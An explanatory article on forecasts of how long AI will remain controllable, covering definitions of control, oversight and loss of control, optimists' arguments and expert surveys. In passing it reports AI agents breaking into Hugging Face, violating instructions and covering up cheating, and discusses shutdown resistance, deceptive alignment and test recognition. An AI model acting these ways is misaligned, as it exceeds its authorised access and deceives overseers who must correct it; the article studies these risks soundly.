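# How long AI systems are expected to stay controllable and predictable

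## What does it mean for an AI system to stay controllable and predictable?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is controllable to the degree that people can direct, stop and correct it, and predictable to the degree that they can say in advance when it will behave correctly and safely and when it will not. Some researchers and companies expect AI systems to keep both properties for decades, while others expect control to fail within years. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use terms differently. "Control" alone has several meanings in the technical literature. The way engineers build these systems also matters, because it differs from ordinary programming.

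### From training to agents

A conventional program is a list of instructions written by a person, but nearly all prominent AI systems today are built on neural networks. A neural network has layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons in the brain. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, and passes on a result. These connection strengths, called weights, and some other learned numbers are the network's parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in his essay Keep the Future Human, puts the number of parameters at billions or trillions.

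Engineers find these numbers through training instead of typing them in. Early in training, a network meant to label photographs may give the label "cat" a probability of 2% when shown a cat. A score called the loss measures how far that is from the right answer. The training program works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next photograph. After a huge number of repetitions, the network labels most pictures correctly. A language model is trained in much the same way, except that its first task is to predict text.

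The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence up to December 2025 with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes several stages in developing today's large models. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it using chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then combine the model with other software and put it to real use, which is called deployment. The model's parameters do not change during ordinary use, though developers often update them later, and fixed parameters do not by themselves guarantee fixed behaviour.

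Training can also produce behavior the developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and passed the coin by. It had scored well in training because getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding tools, such as a browser, a command line or memory, and software that connects them. The model receives a goal and outputs a command. The software runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which outputs the next command, and so on until the task ends. This matters a great deal for control, because the model's output can now take effect without a person acting on it, and a bad command may run before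 anyone has read it.

### Control and oversight

Legislators and standards bodies often demand "human oversight" of AI without saying what it consists of. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews the literature on AI and management and proposes distinguishing control from oversight by when each happens and what it is for. In this account, control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failure. Oversight either reviews what a system has already done or works at the level of policy and governance. It aims to detect and correct failures and to give people a reason to avoid future ones.

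Their examples show the difference between control and oversight. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraud the day after, which is good enough because it can often reverse the payment at an acceptable cost.

Control requires that somebody has either defined in advance what the system may do or can judge its actions in real time. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines, the system must also be known and the feedback sufficient. A general-purpose agent on the open internet makes all these conditions harder to meet. Oversight depends above all on the ability to notice a failure. Manheim and Homewood doubt that a person watching a language model change the code of a complex program can do this, because even the program's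 own developers often do not understand what a change will affect. They also warn about employees whose job is to click "approve" in a process that leaves no room for independent judgement.

The distinction between control and oversight is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, as oversight because it prevents nothing until somebody applies a control. An inspector at the end of a production line can count as oversight of the machines or as part of the control of the whole line, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. For most purposes, human control means that people can direct, stop and correct a system before or while it acts, while oversight means that they can review what it did and hold someone to account, perhaps too late to have stopped it. A promise of continued human oversight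 is therefore much weaker than a promise of continued control, and Manheim and Homewood consider after-the-fact methods insufficient to prevent a loss of control.

Even in the stronger sense, "control" can mean several things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that distinguishes four kinds. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally, which is dangerous when an order is carelessly worded and impossible when the order is "disobey me". Under implicit control, it interprets orders with common sense. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person probably wants, and under delegated control, it acts without orders, based on an estimate of what people would approve of. Each step reduces the harm from literal obedience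 but leaves people with less control. Two forecasters could therefore both predict "human control in 2050" when one means that people can switch AI systems off and the other means that the systems run most things on what they presume is humanity's behalf.

Control also differs from alignment. An aligned system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safeguards might keep a system under control even if its objectives are wrong.

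### Bounded, predictable, controllable

A system is bounded if its range of actions stays within what its designers or operators allowed. Aguirre's example is a top chess program. No human can predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them could beat it, but it generally does nothing except play chess. General-purpose models are not limited to one task in this way. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, to generate text, and the model turned out to have many abilities that its developers had neither predicted nor intended.

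The chess program also shows that predictability depends on what one is trying to predict. An observer can be nearly certain that it will beat an amateur without knowing its next move. *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 paper by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, bases its definition on predicting whether the outcome will be valid, meaning correct, safe or whatever else people care about, rather than what exactly the system will do. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, needs to foresee whether it will arrive safely, but not every turn.

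They then measure *un*predictability as the smallest error that any available forecaster could achieve:

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\big]$$

Here *i* is the task, *s* the system and *u* the user. *V* is the validity of the outcome and *v* the value it takes. The forecast $\hat{p}$ comes from a family of forecasters $F_b$ with a limited budget *b* of data, computing power or information, and *S* is a rule that penalises bad forecasts. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the system succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

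On this definition a system can err all the time and still be perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues imagine a program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments. If it always picks a wrong department, its accuracy is zero, and anyone who knows this can foretell the result every time: *Q* is 0, exactly as for a program that is always right. A program that picks a department at random is right one time in five, and the best forecast of its success is 20% each time, for an average Brier score of 0.16. (The paper gives the random program a "predictability" of 0.20, which looks like a slip. By its own definition, someone who always bet on a mistake would be right four times in five.)

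In a second, more practical example, six self-driving cars each complete 62.5% of journeys successfully. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell which trips to refuse. No simple rule based on bends or fog predicts the failures of cars E and F. Unlike E and F, car A has a range of conditions in which people can rely on it, even though its average success rate is the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls this range the validity envelope and defines it as the largest set of conditions in which expected validity stays above one chosen level and the forecasting error stays below another.

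Controlling a system requires some of this foresight. A driver who is supposed to take the wheel in difficult conditions can't do it well without knowing early enough that they are coming. But foresight alone doesn't give anyone control. If a thermostat's contacts fuse, the heating runs day and night whatever the tenant sets on the dial. If the boiler's only switch is in a locked cellar and only the landlord has the key, the tenant can predict that the heating will stay on, but only the landlord can turn it off. Anyone who claims that a system is "under control" therefore needs to say which person or institution controls it.

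### Loss of control and boundary violations

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require systems able to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, while experts differed widely on how likely such scenarios are. Their analysis concerns active loss of control, in which systems evade or resist people. They separately discuss passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that their formal authority means little.

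Other definitions include much less severe cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares several. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily require that the loss be irreversible. Uuk and colleagues count any case where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which would make much ordinary unpredictability a loss of control. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, found the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails counts as a loss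 of control.

It is better to use a separate term, boundary violation, for the smaller event in which a system acts outside its authorised scope but people can still stop and correct it. Suppose a company sets an agent to repair a program on one server, and the agent finds a password and uses it to log in to a second server. An administrator notices, revokes the password and restores the files. This is a boundary violation, but it would have been a loss of control if the agent had copied itself to machines that nobody could find or switch off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports this distinction by observing that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one.

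Some events fall in between. Stix and colleagues sort events into three degrees by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Deviation causes limited harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. ("Bounded" here describes the damage, not the system's permitted actions.) Strict loss of control is permanent and on the scale of human extinction. Probably only the worst "bounded" events would meet the Safety Report's test of "extremely costly", and no agreed figure marks the threshold.

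### What makes a forecast of control checkable

The forecast that AI will remain "controllable for the foreseeable future" is almost impossible to contradict because it has no end date, threshold or probability. Without a threshold for loss of control, the forecaster can dismiss any incident as minor, and a critic can count any chatbot's misbehavior as a refutation. Without a probability, a bad outcome might only have been bad luck. The forecaster may also have made an unstated assumption, such as that governments would regulate in time.

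A checkable forecast states a date, a threshold, a probability and a condition. For example: *if no binding international pause on training larger models comes into force, there is a 5% probability that before 1 January 2036 an AI system will keep running for 30 days after its operator and a national government have both tried to shut it down.* If such a pause does come into force, the forecast is void. Otherwise it is graded with the Brier score, where lower is better. The forecaster scores 0.0025 if no such event occurs and about 0.90 if one does, while a pessimist who had said 40% would score 0.16 or 0.36. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means people expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

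Long-range forecasts are still hard to test. Suppose an optimist gives human control a 90% chance of lasting thirty years. If the risk is the same every year, that means a yearly chance of loss of about 0.35%. A pessimist who puts the yearly chance at 3% would give control only a 40% chance of lasting that long. But over the first five years, the optimist would give control a 98% chance of lasting and the pessimist 86%, so five years without a loss of control would do little to show which of them is right. Forecasts of boundary violations can be checked much sooner, because these events are less extreme and people would still be able to count them afterward. How much people can learn from them about the risk of losing control depends on whether the same weaknesses would cause both.

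## Who has predicted decades of human control, and for what reasons?

Most people who predict decades of human control over AI do so because they expect machines as generally capable as people to be far off. Even if they are right, less capable machines might still escape control. Few of these forecasters name a number of years, and none of those below gives a numerical probability, so hardly any of their forecasts can be strictly checked.

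### The predictions and their dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the longest timeline. In a November 2014 blog post, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing progress in one part of AI with the far larger job of building a machine with a will of its own. In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he argued that dangerous machines will develop too gradually to take anyone by surprise, because people will first have dealt with many less capable machines that are merely annoying.

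In September 2016, the first study panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which reviews the field every few years, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and it did not expect machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own in the near future. It gave no date for "near future"; the 2030 in the title is how far ahead it looked at AI in city life. In October, a committee of the US National Science and Technology Council addressed the question in the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. Taken literally, that means 2036 at the earliest. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent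 AI should have little effect on current policy.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, writing for Project Syndicate in February 2017, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too difficult to achieve and "certainly not in our foreseeable future". She gave no year. She did expect trouble from autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 *Scientific American* article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, bases its argument on machines' goals, so it depends less on a timetable.

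By 2022 some optimists no longer based their case for human control on slow AI progress. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expected AI to overtake people over the next few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery. They still thought the evidence did not support the usual stories about losing control. They set no end date for human control and presented their claims as more likely true than false.

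The fullest statement of the long view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades, but they give no year for their claim that people can remain in control of AI, saying only that it covers "the foreseeable future". They offer this as the median outcome, decline to give probabilities, and admit that they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

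The sceptics of 2026 are no more exact. In a March post for the blog Patent Docs, Michael Borella wrote that the AI apocalypse was "almost certainly not coming" and that he expected regulation to keep people in charge through the coming decades. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gave a September interview to the journalist Ezra Klein in which he called the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, irresponsible and said that laboratories unable to control their models should not release them. That is more a rule for companies than a forecast, but it makes little sense unless one expects most laboratories to be able to follow it.

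Behind these statements are five different arguments, and several of the authors use more than one.

### Capability will grow slowly

The White House committee, Boden and Borella all base their predictions on slow progress. Slow progress implies lasting control only if a machine must match people across a wide range of tasks before it can escape their control, and if no such machine will exist for decades.

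Borella gives the most detailed recent case for the second premise. A language model predicts likely text, and he says it cannot tell its good guesses from its bad ones. The supply of human writing to train it on is running out. Progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then GPT-4 was dramatic, but he considers later gains much smaller. He also reports LeCun's view that AI needs a "world model" to get beyond sophisticated text prediction. A world model is an internal representation of things like three-dimensional space, cause and effect, and the fact that an object still exists when nobody sees it. Building one would take vast amounts of video and sensor data and even more computing power than today's largest language models use. These doubts of LeCun's are about one design, so a working world model would remove them. Borella leaves open whether such models are the next step or an expensive detour.

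Progress could be faster than this. Even if it isn't, the premise about breadth can fail, because a program that is mediocre at most things but superb at breaking into computers might get past its operators without being generally intelligent. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and it matters a good deal for the forecasts of 2016 and 2017, which focused on when *general* AI would arrive. Fast or jagged progress would not weaken the other arguments. Barak and Edelman, for instance, assume that AI will be superhuman at hacking and are still optimistic.

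### Machines have no drive to resist

LeCun and Zador argue that people seek power because their ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, and those who competed well left more descendants. AI systems have no such history. Their designers give them their objectives and don't need to add an urge to dominate. LeCun and Zador conclude that even a very intelligent machine would have no reason to fight a shutdown. Huang has a similar view. According to 董's Chinese report of the Klein interview, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he regards AI as software that has an objective function (a formula for what counts as success) but no will.

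An AI system can resist human control without wanting power for its own sake, because its task can give it a reason to resist. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips seeks control of the world's resources because they help it make paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more everyday example: a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. A system can also learn objectives its designers did not intend, as the agent that ran to the coin's old location did.

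Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that OpenAI's agents acted of their own volition when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Its two authors are sceptical about catastrophe and disclaim any special knowledge of AI, but even they are not reassured, because the agents still violated instructions, broke into databases and covered up cheating. A machine may well have no will, but that does not help an administrator who is trying to lock it out of a server.

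If the argument about drives fails, slow capability growth could still keep AI systems under human control. A weak system that resists shutdown is a nuisance, but people can still turn it off.

### Developers will build tools and services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests that people may never need a general agent with long-term goals, which might be dangerous. He calls the alternative "comprehensive AI services". He assumes that valuable work divides into tasks with a definite product and a limited budget of time and resources. Specialised systems can learn to do each of these tasks, eventually better than any person. AI research also consists of such tasks, so even very rapid improvement of AI can run through many separate services while people choose what to improve. Drexler concludes that society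 can have superhuman ability in every field without building a general agent with long-term goals.

A company looking for a new drug, for example, might use one service to propose molecules and another to predict which are toxic. Each stops when it has delivered its result, and a chemist decides what to do next. Drexler argued that general ability does not depend on building a dangerous agent, though he did not deny that somebody could build one.

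Barak and Edelman add a reason why such an agent might not win even if somebody built it. They separate short-term AI, whose products people can judge on their merits (a piece of code, a bridge design), from long-term AI, which pursues strategies over years. Then they imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The second firm has a decisive advantage only if extra intelligence improves long-range strategy, and they doubt that it does. Economies and societies are chaotic, so small differences grow until, past some horizon, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

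Barak and Edelman's evidence for this includes test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2 above it, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range jobs depend less on raw cognitive ability. This evidence is fairly weak, because medical schools select for exam results and because scores within the human range are a poor guide to a machine far beyond any doctor. Their point about trust is stronger. The only full explanation of an AI chief executive's strategy might be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like the reason for sacrificing a queen in chess, and a sensible board would hesitate to follow such a strategy blindly.

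The weak point of the services model is that customers may not want it. Someone who has to brief and check forty services may prefer one agent that does the whole job, and companies will sell what people buy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the optimists, call the wish to let AI do larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation" that makes the work harder to follow and control. They expect the resulting risks to slow this trend.

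The argument for lasting human control through AI services also has a technical problem, because developers can easily turn an existing language model into an agent by adding tools and connecting software. Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning, the training method they associated with long-term goals, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it routinely in post-training. If agents do replace services, the argument fails, though agents might still spread slowly or prove easy to stop.

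### Aguirre's condition

Aguirre agrees that people can keep control of tools, but he does not expect companies to stop at tools. He believes companies want AGI because it would replace workers outright, and governments want it because they fear their rivals. He thinks people can stay in charge if governments prevent the building of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose systems, but he sees no meaningful way to control such systems if they are built.

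Aguirre would forbid systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. "Tool AI" may be very strong in some of these respects as long as it doesn't combine all three at that level. A superhuman program for one scientific task qualifies, and so does a broad assistant that needs constant supervision. Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power used to train and run AI and to put hard caps on both. Security features in the chips could enforce part of this, since only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves negligence, and makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He leaves room for more independent systems later, once people understand them well enough and have deliberately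 chosen to build them.

Aguirre's forecast depends on his proposed caps holding everywhere, so he wants international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. A government that quietly let one company exceed the caps could defeat the proposal even if every tool elsewhere worked perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the policy itself because they think keeping powerful AI in few hands would concentrate power and make society less resilient, which would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

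### Adoption is slow and institutions keep people in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the feared loss of control as two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, meaning more ability to change their environment, and humans then lose control of these systems. Those who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable, so they try to give powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step, and they believe the ordinary difficulty of putting a new technology to use already blocks much of it.

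Their argument depends on distinguishing methods, applications and adoption. A new language model is an advance in methods. A product that uses the model to draft legal filings is an application. Adoption happens when a law firm changes the way it works to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of such changes through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a jump in methods need not produce a jump in what AI systems are allowed to do.

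Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on history to argue that AI will spread slowly. Forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had done little for productivity, because factories gained much from it only after their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how people worked. AI has spread even more slowly in fields where errors are dangerous. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

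One hospital tool shows why caution is useful. The health software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected conclusions doctors had already reached.

Feedback from the real world is slow to collect. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn by practice, but they have needed more than two decades because each round of driving on real roads has to be safe enough to permit the next. Even the adoption of chatbots looks less rapid when measured in work hours. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

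### How Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control

Slow adoption only gives people more time, and Narayanan and Kapoor have fairly definite views on how to use it. They have little confidence in the two methods that get the most attention, alignment and having a person approve every action. Alignment, they argue, leaves safety decisions to the AI while it is running. Requiring approval for every action loses most of the benefit of automation, and either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful competitor.

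They prefer methods in between, many borrowed from older fields. Auditors examine a system before and during its use. Monitoring alerts a person when the system departs from its normal behaviour. Fail-safes put it into a safe state when something breaks, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold, like the new trading curbs that stock exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010. The rule of least privilege, from cybersecurity, gives each program only the access it needs for its task. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system watch over a stronger one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control, just as factory workers went from shaping metal by hand to supervising machines.

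Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, with regulation filling the gaps. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of four large developers, also came out ahead in the market, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise, which lost its licence, was about to shut down. They also give a counterexample, social media, where nobody could easily trace harm to a particular product and both the market and regulators failed to react in time. AI agents could follow either pattern, probably depending on whether victims can tell which agent harmed them.

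Borella reaches a similar conclusion from error rates. He imagines AI managing the construction of a nuclear power plant and inventing facts in 2% of its decisions, which would mean 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. He concludes that people will stay in the loop wherever mistakes are catastrophic. His argument shows that they should, but whether they will depends on the companies and regulators involved.

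A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, criticizes the historical comparison itself, objecting to the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies". That objection seems logically right. Electricity spread slowly, but no one had to worry that a generator would try to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large exception if the question is whether *all* AI will stay under control.

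The argument's most serious weakness is its premise that danger comes from deployment. If it does, a new model has to get past hospitals, banks and regulators before it can do serious harm. But an agent that gets onto the internet while its developers are still testing it bypasses all of them, so the argument would fail even if adoption stayed slow for another forty years.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since July 2026

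In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again put the transformation at "decades, not months or years". Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which draws on two case studies. They forecast that humans will keep control of AI, but not that AI will be predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

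The break-in at Hugging Face changed part of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. In their essay of 14 September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that they underplayed jaggedness, which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

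They still believe the framework has held up in other respects. The "rogue" agents drew public attention while they were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, which is roughly what one would expect if danger grows step by step. They say known control methods would have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI had not used them adequately. They think extra money will do more good in control than in alignment. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how the companies govern themselves.

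In April 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that staying in control required neither drastic policy interventions nor technical breakthroughs. By September 2026 they were "cautiously optimistic" that control could keep pace with capability, given the right investments and policies, but warned that without enough investment people would not be able to control more capable agents. The 2025 essay had also asked for regulation, so this is a change of degree. Their forecast now has an explicit condition, which brings them closer to Aguirre in one way, though they would disagree with him completely about what the condition should be.

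### Ordinary engineering will solve the problem in time

The last argument treats loss of control as a fixable engineering defect, like overheating in a chip. It needs more premises than the others. Testing has to reveal dangerous behaviour, and engineers have to find its cause and remove it without breaking something else. The system in use has to remain the one that passed the tests, which freezing the parameters is meant to ensure. Some test or proof has to establish that the system will stay within its bounds. All this has to happen before the system is capable of great harm.

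Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well during evaluation and turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on before and after release. They argue that defenders can examine the inside of the system, that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that there are further defences outside the model. They also argue that a system that takes orders too literally would be stopped long before anybody trusted it with something important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

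By 董's account, Huang believes that engineers can solve safety and alignment completely, with methods such as isolating a system from everything it could damage. He says that 80% of Nvidia's research and development effort goes into verification, and estimates that AI laboratories spend about 80% of theirs on capability and 20% on safety evaluation. He wants them to reverse that ratio gradually. His optimism is odd, because his own estimate implies that most of the engineering meant to keep AI safe is not yet happening.

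The comparison with chips also needs care, because a chip has a detailed written specification to verify it against and its circuits stay the same after manufacture, whereas nobody has written down everything a general-purpose agent should and should not do. In *AI #188*, thezvi, a critic of Huang, suggests that Huang expects the laboratories to succeed because he sees safety and alignment as engineering problems. On this account, Huang "turns into a safety hawk" as soon as he supposes they cannot succeed, because his background is in chips, which have to be safe and work every time.

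Each premise can fail separately. A model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A repair might hide a fault instead of removing it, or a system with frozen parameters might behave differently because it has new tools or new notes in its memory. The other arguments could still hold, because they rest on slow AI progress, machines having no drive for power, and hospitals being cautious about buying AI. If engineers could debug and verify these systems, control would depend little on slow progress or cautious hospitals.

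*黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) recounts how Klein put some of these difficulties to Huang. Klein asked what happens if a laboratory cannot itself judge whether its AI is safe, whether competition prevents companies from slowing down, and whether AI that improves itself has left traditional software engineering behind. Huang answered that a laboratory that cannot control its AI must close. But a rule about releasing products does not cover harm done during testing, and a laboratory can follow such a rule only if it notices that it has lost control.

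## What do surveys and forecasters say about how long control will last?

Very few surveys have asked how long people will keep control of AI. The most direct answer comes from a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners, whose median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. A much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers asked whether future systems will surprise people, whether users will be able to learn why a system made a choice, and whether failing to control AI could end in human extinction. These answers are numerical, unlike most of the optimists' predictions, but they vary enormously between respondents and change with the wording of the question.

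### A ten-year forecast from national security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report on a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, including retired generals, diplomats and former senior officials, and 93% had some experience with AI policy, risk or strategy.

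The respondents' median estimate was a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so few respondents may hold a view close to the median.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report this result without specifying how severe or lasting a loss of control must be to count as "outside human control". Respondents may have had in mind anything from an agent running loose on a company's network for an afternoon to machines that nobody can ever switch off. Other answers suggest that many were thinking of something survivable. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within fifty years below 1%. If the same people answered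 both questions, about six in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a loss of control by 2036 but less than 10% to a catastrophe by 2050. The median would probably have been below 33% if the question had used the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Another question asked whether operators could detect that an agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Almost half of respondents (48%) said that this "depends entirely on implementation", and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Respondents split evenly, 39% confident and 39% sceptical, on whether reliable warning signs would come before an "AGI-like" system, one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Their median date for such a system was 2032. In written comments, several pointed out that the government has no procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision. One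 expected warning signs but wondered whether anyone would be "sufficiently prepared for the larger event".

Some were more worried about passive loss of control. When respondents ranked the threats AI poses to US national security, 39% put humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three. One described the danger as "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI", along with the loss of human skills and of backups that AI had made redundant. More respondents (72%) put misuse by adversaries in their top three, which can do serious damage even when the AI does exactly what its user wants.

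The 33% is a forecast from before the AI incidents of July and August 2026 became public. The survey closed one day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the answers alongside these incidents, and write that respondents were living through some of the most serious AI incidents to date, the incident reports they cite all date from 21 July or later. The timing makes the forecast more useful for comparing with what happened, but less useful as a guide to what the respondents think now. Even before July, several said their forecasts had shortened in recent months.

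The survey is a limited measure of expert opinion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI an important policy issue were more likely to be in the institute's networks and more likely to reply. The foreword says the institute chose the sample size to keep the audience from being overly biased in either direction, but a larger sample reduces only random error, not bias in who is invited or who replies. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, also has a position on the subject. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These limits don't show that 33% is too high, but they mean the figure can't be taken to represent the views of security experts in general.

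One of the report's headline results also rests on fewer answers than it seems to. The foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people out of 111. Of those asked for an acceptable level, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

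### What AI researchers expected in 2023

For the larger survey, the research group AI Impacts wrote in October 2023 to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 15% of those contacted. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk, the invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. This seems to have worked fairly well, since only about one participant in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions repeated those of surveys in 2016 and 2022, but two of the questions that matter most for predictability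 were new.

In the first of these, respondents judged how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, related to such things as predictability, trustworthiness, self-direction and how easily users could get round a system's safety rules. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. For ten of the eleven, the median answer was an even chance or better. An early version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the percentages for the three traits with the widest agreement. In that version, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, 81.4% that some would talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69.1% that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise people.

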